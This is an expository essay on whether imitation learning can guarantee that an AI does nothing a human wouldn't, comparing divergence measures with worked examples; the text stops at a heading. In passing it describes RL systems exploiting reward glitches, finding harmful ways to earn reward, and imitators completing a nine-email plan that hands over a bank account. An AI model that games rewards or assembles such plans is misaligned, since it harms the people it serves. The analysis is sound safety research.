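# Whether imitation can guarantee that an AI won't do anything a human wouldn't do

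## Copying a person as a way to make AI safe

One way to build an AI system is to have it predict what a particular person would do in its situation, and then do that. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called such a system a "copycat" in *Against mimicry*, a short blog post from around 2015. A copycat that handles someone's email would predict the reply that person would have written to each message, and send it. It would not pursue a goal of its own, such as an empty inbox.

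The appeal of copying a person is the simple promise that the system "never does anything you wouldn't do". Most people wouldn't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world, so an AI that does only what they would do won't either. Christiano thought this ruled out most catastrophic outcomes in an unusually simple and robust way.

The usual alternative to copying a person is to build a machine that pursues a goal. In *Approval directed agents*, another essay from the same blog, Christiano described the worry that if artificial agents as smart as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as ours do. Goals are also hard to write down. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program that learns to play video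 games by earning reward for its score. If it finds a glitch that yields points, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, and a more capable program will find more glitches. To prevent this, a designer has to define "bad" in advance for every situation the system might reach. With a copycat, nobody needs to define what counts as a takeover or explain why it would be wrong, because the behaviour the system copies already reflects the person's unwillingness to attempt one.

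Christiano himself said that this promise is conditional, since the AI won't scheme unless you would in its place. Even a perfect copy is only as safe as the person it copies would be in the same position, so a copy of a con artist runs cons and a copy of a careless clerk loses files.

*Against mimicry* probably dates from September 2015 or shortly before. Taylor and colleagues date its sequel, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, to 19 September 2015. The sequel is about how to keep some benefits of direct imitation without the "fundamental obstruction" described in *Against mimicry*, so it was almost certainly written later. The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* also lists *Against mimicry* immediately before the sequel, though the index isn't strictly in date order.

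### Learning by copying and learning by reward

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. People have policies in this sense, even if nobody could write them down. For example, the owner of the inbox might accept seventy out of a hundred invitations of the same kind and decline the other thirty. The *demonstrator* is the person whose policy the AI should copy, and the *imitator* is the system that training produces.

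The simplest way to make an imitator is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record many examples of what the demonstrator saw and did. For each recorded situation, the learning program assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, then adjusts itself to give the action the demonstrator took a higher probability next time. It receives no information about whether that action was good. After training, the engineers use the program to act. It predicts how likely the demonstrator would be to take each possible action, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and carries it out.

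In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Nothing in the basic procedure refers to what a person would do, so if a trick that no person has ever thought of earns a high reward, training strengthens it. This is how reinforcement learning can produce systems that are better than any teacher, and it's also why, unlike imitation, it doesn't promise a system that only does what a human would do.

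Imitation was more common in 2015 than researchers tended to think. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. Reinforcement learning was the exception that stood out most to him. He thought the problem with scaling up methods that copy people was less that they would become dangerous than that they might stop working, and that developers would then replace them or add something to them. The development of language models has since roughly matched this forecast.

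Taylor and colleagues made "robust human imitation" one of the eight topics on their agenda. They suggested that an AI might safely aim to do whatever a trusted human would have done after some time to think. But they also saw a danger in scoring a capable agent on how well it matches what the person would have done, if the agent can act on the world to improve the match. It could, for example, operate on the person's brain to find out what they would have done. Such an agent is again pursuing a goal, that of accurate imitation. An imitator looks safe only if it learns from records of what people did and has no reason to change the world to improve its predictions.

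They wanted a strong guarantee, for instance that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. As far as they knew, nobody had yet worked out which human-imitation tasks could come with any guarantee.

### What it means to be "in the AI's situation"

Copying what you would do in the AI's place is hard to define, because you are not a computer. Christiano's answer was to imagine a user who operates the AI by remote control. The user still acts in their own interest, but all their actions take the form of the AI's outputs, such as motor commands for a robot or text for a chatbot. "What you would do in its situation" then means what you would do at the controls, which engineers can record.

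The person at the controls will usually know things that the AI doesn't. Christiano thought the prediction problem would account for this, since the AI can predict the person's behaviour from whatever sensor readings it has. That is right as a definition, but then the promise that the AI won't do "anything you wouldn't do" has to mean anything you wouldn't do, judging only by the AI's own inputs. Suppose a woman steers a delivery cart from her desk, and on three trips out of ten a colleague phones to tell her that the gate ahead is locked, so she stops. The AI has the camera picture but no phone, and on camera a locked gate looks just like an open one. The best possible predictor will stop on three trips out of ten, at random, so on some trips it will drive at a locked gate, which she would never do after taking the call. Its behaviour still matches hers perfectly, given what the camera shows.

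People are also bad at some of the jobs we'd like robots to do, and they do even worse when they have to steer the robot by hand. Christiano proposed to fix this by copying a person who has help from other AI systems.

Another objection is that prediction is an indirect way to get things done, such as designing a bridge by modeling an engineer. Christiano replied that a predictor may use any technique that helps it predict. If a person is going to follow a sensible plan, a planning algorithm is a good tool for forecasting that plan, so the predictor solves much of the problem in the course of predicting.

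I think this reply mostly succeeds, but it has costs.

Taylor and colleagues doubted that a system could imitate a human engineer designing a new type of jet engine, or a topologist answering mathematical questions. The system might need a detailed psychological model of the person, and building one could be much harder than training a system to do engineering directly. Language models have weakened that doubt, since training on text prediction produced systems that write usable code without anyone building in a theory of the programmer's mind. A predictor that contains a planner also raises a safety concern, because the copycat was attractive for lacking one. If the predictor gets the person's goal slightly wrong, it may plan well towards the wrong goal.

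### How far today's models are imitators

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts out by learning to imitate text. In this first stage, called *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This is a form of behaviour cloning in which the demonstrator is everyone who wrote any of the text. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it would be if the model copied one trusted person. A perfect predictor of the internet would write only what someone on the internet might write, but that includes what a fraudster might write.

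Developers then train the model further, in a stage called *post-training*. For part of this stage the model still imitates worked examples of good answers, though computers now generate many of them. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model might attempt mathematics or programming problems and earn reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners trained to stay close to a purely predictive "base policy". That makes them hybrids of imitation and reinforcement learning, and the share of reinforcement learning varies a great deal.

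The most detailed figures come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose computing Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. For the larger reasoning model, training the base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). The post-training specific to that model took about 97,000, or roughly 8% of the final run, and most of it was reinforcement learning. When failed runs and experiments are included, reinforcement learning made up 17% of the compute for the whole family. Generating the model's own attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, used 87% of the energy in the reasoning model's post-training. The model learned from scores on these attempts rather than from a demonstrator's examples.

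Coding models can be trained with much more reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged base model. Post-training used more compute than the base model's entire pretraining (*Introducing Composer 1.5*, 2026). For a later version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the company Moonshot. That 85% covers more than reinforcement learning, since Cursor's recipe for the preceding version also included more pretraining, which again trains the model to predict text.

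Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable shares, so the evidence for the largest developers is indirect. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, its 2025 model, as for Grok 3. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

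The imitation stage is still needed. In small-scale experiments, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When compute was limited, using nearly all of it for pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting point. For a model with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as compute increased. In larger models, extra reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds, and sometimes slightly lowered it. That measure gives little credit for getting the answer right on the first try, so it may understate what reinforcement learning adds.

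The amount of compute spent on reinforcement learning is a poor measure of how far a model has moved from human behaviour. A short run could teach a habit that no human writer ever had, and a long run could mostly make the model more reliable at things people already do. Still, a frontier model in 2026 is not a pure imitator, so having started as a predictor of human text does not guarantee that it won't do anything a human wouldn't do.

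Resembling a person isn't enough to make an AI safe either, because a system can have someone's voice and manner and still do things that person would refuse to do. *AI Automatons* (2025) describes a growing number of systems designed to mimic people's behaviour, work or likeness.

### Christiano's two conclusions

Christiano judged the copycat approach more sensible than it first appears but ultimately seriously flawed, because humans and machines have very different capabilities. A machine that beats people at many things may be unable to match them at others, so in any rich domain its imitation will be approximate. Its behavior then depends on how it approximates the person, and the closest match may be useless. In his example, a robot that can't stack blocks as fast as a person comes closest to imitating that person by failing every time.

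He concluded that we have no guarantee that an imitator won't do anything its demonstrator wouldn't do. He thought we shouldn't want one either, because a machine with different abilities should sometimes do something the person never does, such as the robot stacking the blocks slowly.

Whether a guarantee exists and whether it is worth wanting are separate questions. The first is largely mathematical, once someone has defined exactly what "won't do" means and what the imitator had to learn from. *Against mimicry* offers an example but no general proof, so a theorem could still be proved either way. The second depends on how much useful behaviour the guarantee would forbid along with the catastrophes, and no theorem about imitators can settle that alone.

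## What "won't do anything I wouldn't do" can mean exactly

Proving or refuting the promise that an AI "won't do anything I wouldn't do" requires defining "I", "would" and "do", and choosing a way to measure how far the AI's behaviour is from a person's. The choice of measure matters most for rare disasters, because an imitator can pass a strict-looking test of similarity and still have a 1% chance of doing something that the person would do once in a billion tries.

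### Who "I" is, and what counts as "would"

In the simplest case, "I" is one person, such as the owner of the inbox whose email the copycat answers. Cohen and colleagues, whose paper takes its title from the promise, let the trusted actions come from a random sample of people. They require only that these people avoid the particular bad outcomes in question. For a language model that has only been pretrained, "I" is everyone who wrote any of the training text.

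One dangerous member can weaken the promise for the whole pool. Suppose one person in a million would wipe their employer's files given the chance, and nobody else ever would. A perfect copy of anyone else never wipes the files, but a perfect copy of the whole pool behaves like a member picked at random, so it wipes them in one run out of a million. The chance is much higher if its instructions read as though that person wrote them, because a good predictor uses every clue about whose behaviour it is continuing.

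Taken strictly, "I wouldn't do that" means the probability of my doing it is zero. But people make mistakes, so for most bad actions the probability is probably tiny rather than zero. A careful person who would never delete a client's records on purpose might still delete them by clicking on the wrong folder. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover what the person would do very rarely as well as what they would never do.

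"Rarely" is also ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean per message or in total. If the inbox owner would send a ruinous email once in a billion messages, she will almost certainly never send one in her life. A perfect copy of her would send them at the same rate, but if it answers a billion messages for a large company's customers, it has a 63% chance of sending at least one.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argued that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. People tolerate many bad events that happen one time in a hundred, but they work hard to keep devastating ones much rarer. So when a person almost never does something, there may be a very good reason. A good definition of the promise should be sensitive to this difference, which some standard definitions miss.

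An imitator has seen only some of a person's behaviour, so it can't be certain what the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues contrast "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They read the first as a ban on actions that the person would definitely never do, given the imitator's information, and the second as a ban on actions that the person might never do, given the same information. The second ban is safer, but it also blocks harmless actions that the imitator hasn't seen often enough.

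### Actions, sequences and outcomes

"Do" can refer to a single action, a sequence of actions, or their consequences. An imitator can match a person perfectly on single actions but badly on sequences.

Suppose a firm doesn't let the person who adds a new supplier to the payment system also approve that supplier's first invoice, because someone who could do both could invent a supplier and collect the money. Two clerks share the work. For each new supplier, Ana either adds the supplier or approves the invoice, each half the time, and the other clerk does the rest. An imitator then replaces Ana, but it handles each request in a fresh session with no record of its earlier actions. It adds half of the suppliers and approves half of the invoices, so it matches Ana perfectly when each action is judged separately. But its two choices are independent, so it does both for one supplier in four.

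We can avoid this failure by asking whether each action is human-like given everything that has happened so far. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. So if the imitator matches Ana exactly at every step, given the full history, it also matches her on every sequence. When the match is only approximate, tests on single actions can miss most of the mismatch. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) proved in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that, for a broad family of distance measures, the distance between two policies' whole trajectories is at least as large as the distance between their average mixtures of situations and actions.

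Even a perfect step-by-step record of what a person does can be used to carry out a plan that the person would never carry out in practice. For example, nine emails might together hand control of a company's bank account to a stranger. One confirms a phone number, another asks the bank for a form, and none of them looks odd. If the inbox owner would write the next email in the series one time in ten at each point, she would send all nine with a probability of one in a billion. But if another system picks the next email in the series at each point, it can complete the plan every time, using only steps that she would take at least one time in ten.

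People who want an imitator usually care most about outcomes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say the purpose of imitation is to make events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting. This requires an assumption they call fairness, which is that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If a bank clerk approves requests from a machine without checking but phones to check requests from a person, identical emails will have different results.

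The mathematics can express each of these readings as an *event*, which is any set of possible histories. "The bank account ends up in a stranger's hands" is an event, and so is "the next email goes to the bank". Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define harmful responses from a language model this way. They add the rule that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so apologizing after offering a bribe doesn't make the response harmless.

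### Five versions of the promise

Let p be the probability that the demonstrator causes some event, and q the probability that the imitator causes it. Each version of the promise puts a limit on q. The table gives that limit for the nine-email plan, where p is 10⁻⁹, and for an event that the demonstrator never causes. The sizes are only examples, and each applies to complete sequences of actions.

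| Version of the promise | Example size | Highest q if p = 10⁻⁹ | Highest q if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support containment | none needed | 100% | 0 |
| Ratio bound | 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 0 |
| Reverse KL bound | 1 nat | 5.9% | 0 |
| Total variation bound | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| Forward KL bound | 0.01 nats | 1% | 1% |

*Support containment* is the most literal version. It means that the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Formally, the support of a policy is the set of action sequences to which it gives more than zero probability, and the imitator's support must lie inside the demonstrator's. But if the demonstrator would do something once in a billion tries, the imitator may do it every time. Support containment is therefore much weaker than a ratio bound, even though it sounds like the strongest promise available.

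A *ratio bound* of k means that the imitator's probability q of any event is at most k times the demonstrator's probability p. If k is 100, the imitator's probability of carrying out the nine-email plan is at most one in ten million. If p is zero, q is also zero, so a ratio bound implies support containment. An agent called a quantilizer, which samples at random from the best 1% of a person's actions, has a ratio bound of 100 by design.

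Checking each complete output is enough to establish a ratio bound. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this fact to limit copying. It compares a model with a "safe" model that has never seen a given copyrighted work. If every output is at most k times as likely under the model as under the safe one, then adding up the probabilities of all outputs that resemble the work shows that the model is also at most k times as likely to copy it.

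The next version uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It has a direction. Let H(x) be the probability that the human produces a complete sequence x, and M(x) the probability that the machine does. The *reverse KL* is

KL(imitator‖demonstrator) = Σ M(x) ln( M(x) / H(x) ),

where the sum runs over all sequences. In words: let the imitator act, ask how many times more likely its behaviour was under its own policy than under the person's, take the logarithm, and average over many runs. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. If the imitator ever does something with H(x) equal to zero, the ratio is infinite and so is the reverse KL. Any finite limit on the reverse KL therefore implies support containment.

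A ratio bound limits the largest ratio, while a reverse KL bound limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm. An average can't exceed the maximum, so a ratio bound of k keeps the reverse KL at or below ln k. A reverse KL bound doesn't limit the largest ratio in the same way, because an enormous ratio adds little to the average if it is rare enough.

To see how much it can hide, sort all sequences into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't. Merging outcomes in this way never increases the KL divergence, a fact that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove for a whole family of related measures. So if the reverse KL is at most 1 nat, then

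q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ 1.

With p at 10⁻⁹, the largest q that fits within the 1-nat limit is 5.9%. Carrying out the plan every time would use ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats, so 1 nat allows it roughly one time in twenty.

Because reverse KL depends on the logarithm of how likely the person is to act, extra reluctance on the person's part helps very little. If the inbox owner would carry out the plan once in 10¹⁸ tries instead of once in 10⁹, the limit on the imitator falls only from 5.9% to 2.7%. The two promises also differ when put in the same units, because reverse KL is an average and the ratio bound is a maximum. A ratio bound of 100 corresponds to ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but an imitator that only keeps its reverse KL below 4.6 nats could carry out the nine-email plan a quarter of the time.

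To derive something like a ratio bound from a KL bound, Vyas and colleagues had to assume that the log-ratio nearly always stays close to its average, and their result still includes an allowance for the cases where it doesn't. A small allowance may be acceptable for copyright, but for a catastrophe that people cause once in a billion tries, it could easily be larger than the rest of the bound.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. If it is 0.01, then q is at most p plus 0.01, or about 1% for the nine-email plan. An imitator satisfies this bound if it acts exactly like the inbox owner in 99 runs out of 100 and hands over the bank account in the other, even if she would never hand it over. A rise from one in a billion to 1% and a rise from 1% to 2% count the same under this measure, since both are differences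 of about one percentage point. Total variation therefore lacks the sensitivity that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted.

The *forward KL* swaps the two policies:

KL(demonstrator‖imitator) = Σ H(x) ln( H(x) / M(x) ).

The average now runs over what the person does. Sequences the person never produces have H(x) = 0 and drop out of the sum. They matter only indirectly, because any probability the imitator gives them is unavailable for what the person does.

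To calculate this indirect effect, suppose the person never causes the event and the imitator causes it with probability q. The imitator then has probability 1 − q left for everything else. The forward KL is smallest when the imitator keeps the person's proportions, so that M(x) = (1 − q)H(x) for every sequence the person might produce, and it then equals −ln(1 − q). A forward KL of at most 0.01 nats therefore allows q to be as high as 0.995%. Raising p, the person's probability of causing the event, from zero to 10⁻⁹ changes this limit by far less than a rounding error.

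The same limit of 0.01 nats is much stricter when applied to the reverse KL. It caps the probability of the nine-email plan at about 0.08%, and of anything the person never does at zero. Cohen and colleagues show with a similar two-outcome case that the forward KL can be as small as you like while the reverse KL is infinite. KL divergence also lacks a triangle inequality, so a system that stays close to an imitator need not be close to the person, even if the imitator is.

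Either kind of KL bound implies a total variation bound. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is about 7% for 0.01 nats. This limit is looser than the 1% that the direct calculation gives for rare events because it covers every event, including common ones.

### Why training supplies the forward version

Ordinary training controls the forward KL rather than the reverse KL, because the training data come from the person. Behaviour cloning lowers the average of −ln M(x) over the records, which equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on how varied the person's own behaviour is.

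To calculate the reverse KL, engineers would have to run the imitator and know how likely the person was to do each thing it did, which nobody can observe directly. Ke and colleagues point out that a learner has only samples of the expert's behaviour, and they estimate the reverse KL in other ways, for example by training a second network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. They also consider asking the expert about situations the learner has reached. But a network trained on ten thousand demonstrations has no direct way to distinguish an action the expert takes once in a million tries from one the expert takes once in a billion, so the estimate is likely to be weakest for the rare events that matter here.

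The choice between the two directions matters in robotics. In an example from Ke and colleagues, drivers avoid a tree by steering left or right, and the imitator can represent only a single cluster of steering angles. The forward KL is infinite if the imitator leaves out something the drivers do, but it has no explicit penalty for things they never do, so the best fit covers both sides and the middle, and the car often hits the tree. Under the reverse KL, the best fit is to choose one side. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) recommends the reverse KL because it keeps the imitator away from behaviour that differs greatly from the demonstrations.

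There is a good reason to want the forward KL for a language model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that next-token prediction tends to produce models that give a fair amount of probability to good answers, and that later training depends on this. If a good answer has almost no probability, reinforcement learning has little to strengthen. But the forward KL mainly measures whether a model includes what skilled people write, rather than whether it excludes what no person would write.

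### What happens over a thousand steps

The sizes in the table apply to complete sequences. If they apply to single steps, the promises weaken quickly as the sequence gets longer.

As Cohen and colleagues note, the KL divergence over a system's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A language model with a forward KL of 0.01 nats per token looks like an excellent imitator, but over 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) the total is 10 nats. For an event that the person never causes, the condition becomes −ln(1 − q) ≤ 10, so the imitator's probability q of causing it can be as high as 99.995%.

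An imitator reaches this limit if, at each token, it has a chance of just under 1% of switching to something the person would never write, and otherwise follows the person's probabilities exactly. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without a switch is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Real models don't have to behave this badly, but a measured error of 0.01 nats per token doesn't rule it out.

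A reverse KL of 0.01 nats per token also adds up to 10 nats. That would allow the nine-email plan about half the time, although anything the person never does would still have zero probability. Total variation distances also accumulate. Ke and colleagues bound the distance for a whole trajectory by the number of steps times the average distance per step. At 0.01 per step, the bound no longer limits anything after 100 steps.

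Ratio bounds multiply across steps, so they can fail even faster. If the imitator may be up to ten times as likely as the inbox owner to send each of the nine emails, it may be up to a billion times as likely to carry out the whole plan. It could then always carry out a plan that the owner would carry out once in a billion times. Even with a much tighter bound of 1.1 per step, the combined ratio can exceed a billion after 218 steps.

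The copyright guarantee limits the model's response to a single prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proved that a model can satisfy this guarantee and still let a user recover a protected work word for word. The user asks a fixed series of questions, and each answer reveals a few bits of the work. Every answer is within the limit, because the limit applies to each answer separately and not to the whole series. An AI that takes many actions therefore needs a bound on everything it does in a task, and perhaps on everything it does while in use.

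### Language models and "never"

Ordinary language models don't satisfy strict support containment because of how they produce probabilities. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called *softmax* then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since e to any power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability, apart from numerical rounding. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every possible text gets some probability too. So if there is any text that the demonstrator would never write, the model might write it.

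The training method also encourages this, because the forward KL would be infinite if the model gave zero probability to a token that appeared in the data. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes language models as spreading a little probability over all words to hedge against surprises. It treats a model's output as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one.

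We usually can't say how much probability a model gives to text that people would never write, because nobody knows which texts those are. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where we can say for certain. Before training, a fixed program cuts the text into tokens, and it always cuts the same text in the same way. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the word "the" is a single token in the training data, never "t" followed by "he". The split spelling has a probability of exactly zero in the data, however much data there is, but the model can still produce it.

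Vieira and colleagues proved that removing all such impossible spellings lowers the forward KL by exactly −log(1 − q), where q is the model's chance of producing a text that contains one. This is the same formula as before. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the reduction was 1.4 bits per text, or just under 1 nat, which implies that about 60% of the texts the model produces freely contain something that never occurs in its training data. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the automatic check for impossible spellings occasionally makes mistakes. In one test, the model's total prediction loss was 161.5 bits per text, so a developer who looked only at the total could easily miss the 1.4 bits.

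Odd spellings are harmless, since the reader sees the same word either way, and they are easy to prevent. Vieira and colleagues block any token that would lead to an impossible spelling, which works because a program can check the spelling rule exactly. The same method would not work for plans, because no program can check whether a person would ever carry out a given plan.

Developers have general ways to produce zeros. Under *top-p sampling*, the system keeps the most likely tokens until they account for, say, 95% of the probability and drops the rest. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. Hewitt and colleagues interpret methods like top-p as guesses at the true support. These guesses can be poor. When a document starts with "Donald", a version of GPT-2 gives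 "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p sampling at 95% removes every other continuation, even though people write about other Donalds. These methods also work one token at a time, so they would not stop the nine-email plan, in which every email is fairly likely when the system comes to write it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a language model's answers to one prompt repeatedly. They saw no harmful answers at a setting that favours likely tokens and four at a more random setting. Harmful answers were possible at both settings but rarer at the first.

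### "Won't deliberately"

In a later online discussion, Christiano gave a more modest reason to think that imitation is safer. He wrote that an imitator won't deliberately produce actions that the demonstrator wouldn't, but a model trained on human ratings with reinforcement learning might, because it may find very creative and harmful ways to earn reward.

This is a claim about what the system searches for, whereas the five formal versions are claims about what can happen and how often. A tired typist copying out a bank transfer may enter a wrong account number, and so may a thief. Someone who counts only how often each of them does this could find no difference between them. But the thief chooses the wrong number in order to steal the money, while the typist's errors have nothing to do with stealing and almost never produce the typist's own account number.

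The same distinction applies to the forward KL. A bound of 0.01 nats allows a 1% chance of behaviour that no person would show, and all of that 1% could go to a single plan for stealing money. But ordinary prediction training doesn't favour such a plan over any other mistake. If the imitator's mistakes are roughly random, most will be nonsense, and a plan that needs many correct steps in a row will hardly ever arise by accident.

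Searching over an imitator's outputs changes this even if the imitator stays the same. Suppose the imitator would carry out some harmful trick in one run out of 100,000. Someone who simply runs it will probably never see the trick. But a developer might generate 100,000 attempts, score them automatically and use the one with the highest score. If the trick would outscore every other attempt, there is a 63% chance that the developer ends up using it. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, which can find behaviour that would rarely appear in samples from the imitator.

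"Won't deliberately" could be true of real language models, while strict support containment can't be. But "won't deliberately" is harder to test. A ratio or a KL divergence is a definite number, whereas finding out whether a system did something deliberately requires knowing how it arrived at the action. The claim also depends on the imitator having no goal of its own, which is less certain if it contains a planner. And it doesn't cover disasters that take no planning. An imitator can delete a company's database with one wrong command, even if nothing in it was searching for that command.

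## What an imitator does when it cannot match the human

A limit on how much an imitator may differ from a person is useful only if the imitator can meet it. Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that it often can't, and that its closest imitation may be worthless. *Against mimicry* illustrates this with an example small enough to work out completely.

### The robot that stacks slowly

A person is training a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

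Each trial then has one of three outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot's are 0, 1 − f and f, where f is its failure rate. Suppose training can set f anywhere between 0 and 1. We want f to be 0, but the best imitator may have a different f, depending on how we measure imitation.

| Measure | Never fails (f = 0) | Fails as often as the person (f = 0.05) | Always fails (f = 1) |
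|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the person | 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | 3.0 nats |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 nats | 0.658 nats | 0.593 nats |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If the robot and the person each do one trial, they do the same thing only when both piles collapse. The probability of that is 0.05f, which is highest when the robot always fails.

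The reverse KL is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the only ratio left is 1/0.05, so the reverse KL is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. This robot also satisfies support containment and has a ratio bound of 20. So the robot can avoid doing anything the person wouldn't do only if it never stacks the blocks.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of the two policies' KL divergences from an equal mixture of them. It measures how well a judge can tell the robot from the human after watching one trial, when the judge states the probability that the robot performed it and gets a logarithmic score. Only collapses leave the judge unsure, so the robot is hardest to identify when it fails every time.

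The result is different if the judge only has to say "robot" or "person." When f is above 0.05, the best strategy is to say "robot" whenever the pile collapses, and the judge is then wrong only about the person's collapses. These make up 2.5% of trials if half the trials are the person's. This error rate doesn't depend on f, so the total variation distance is 0.95 for every f from 0.05 to 1. The distance is the same for a robot that usually succeeds and one that never does, but it is larger, and so worse, for a robot that fails less often than the person.

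The robot never produces the fast stack, so the forward KL is infinite for every f and can't rank the robots. But real models usually give some probability to everything. Suppose the robot manages a fast stack in one trial out of a thousand. If it fails in all the others, the forward KL is 6.36 nats. If it fails in 5% of trials and stacks slowly in the rest, the forward KL is 6.51 nats. Slow stacks don't lower the forward KL, and they use up probability that could have gone to collapses, so this measure also favours failure, though only slightly.

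Christiano wrote that always failing is the best imitation under many natural definitions, because it maximises the chance of a match, minimises the KL divergence and makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. By the calculation, he is right about the chance of a match, and about the KL divergence if he meant the reverse direction. Whether the robot is hardest to distinguish depends on how we score the judge. If only right and wrong guesses count, the robot that always fails ties with the one that usually succeeds, and a designer can choose the second, but only for a reason other than its similarity to the person.

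The result also depends on the person's failures. Under the reverse KL, the best imitation keeps only the person's behaviours that the robot can do, and scales up their probabilities until they add to one. Collapsing the pile is the only such behaviour, so its probability rises from 5% to 100%. If the person also stacked slowly in 1% of trials, the robot's best failure rate would drop to five in six. If the person never failed, the robot couldn't do anything the person does, and every measure in the table would give the same value for every f. Training then wouldn't favour any f over another, so the more skilled demonstrator wouldn't produce a better robot.

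Behaviour cloning minimises the forward KL, and other training methods correspond to other measures in the table. Ke and colleagues showed that generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains the imitator against a judge, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They linked total variation to DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. They also asked how a learner that can't match its expert could "fail elegantly and safely". Minimising the reverse KL achieves this in their example of the car and the tree, but it makes the block-stacking robot useless, because failing is the only human behaviour the robot can reproduce.

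### The general argument

Christiano's argument applies beyond the blocks example. Whenever a machine can't copy a person exactly, training favours the behaviour that scores best, which depends on how the scoring penalises different errors. The behaviour we want may be one the person never shows. So we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that developers trained it to imitate someone.

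The argument is strongest when the gap in ability is large. No block-stacking robot gets its total variation distance from the human below 0.95, so none can meet a guarantee that requires 0.01. But if an imitator gets within 0.01 of a person, the guarantee holds, whatever else the imitator is unable to do. A developer who could measure the distance could refuse to use imitators for which it is too large. Measuring it is difficult in practice, because the training loss gives the forward KL only up to an unknown constant.

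Better machines will close some of these gaps. For example, a robot with faster motors could stack the blocks in 3 seconds. Other gaps come from missing information, like the phone call that the delivery cart never hears, and greater capability alone won't close them.

How much harm an imitator does when it can't match the human depends on what human failure looks like in the task. A robot that drops its blocks harms nobody. But if a surgical robot can't reproduce a surgeon's successful operations and can reproduce the rare ones in which the patient dies, its best imitation under the reverse KL is to lose every patient. Each death, taken alone, could have happened under the surgeon, so the robot would still satisfy support containment.

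### Scoring only whether the blocks are stacked

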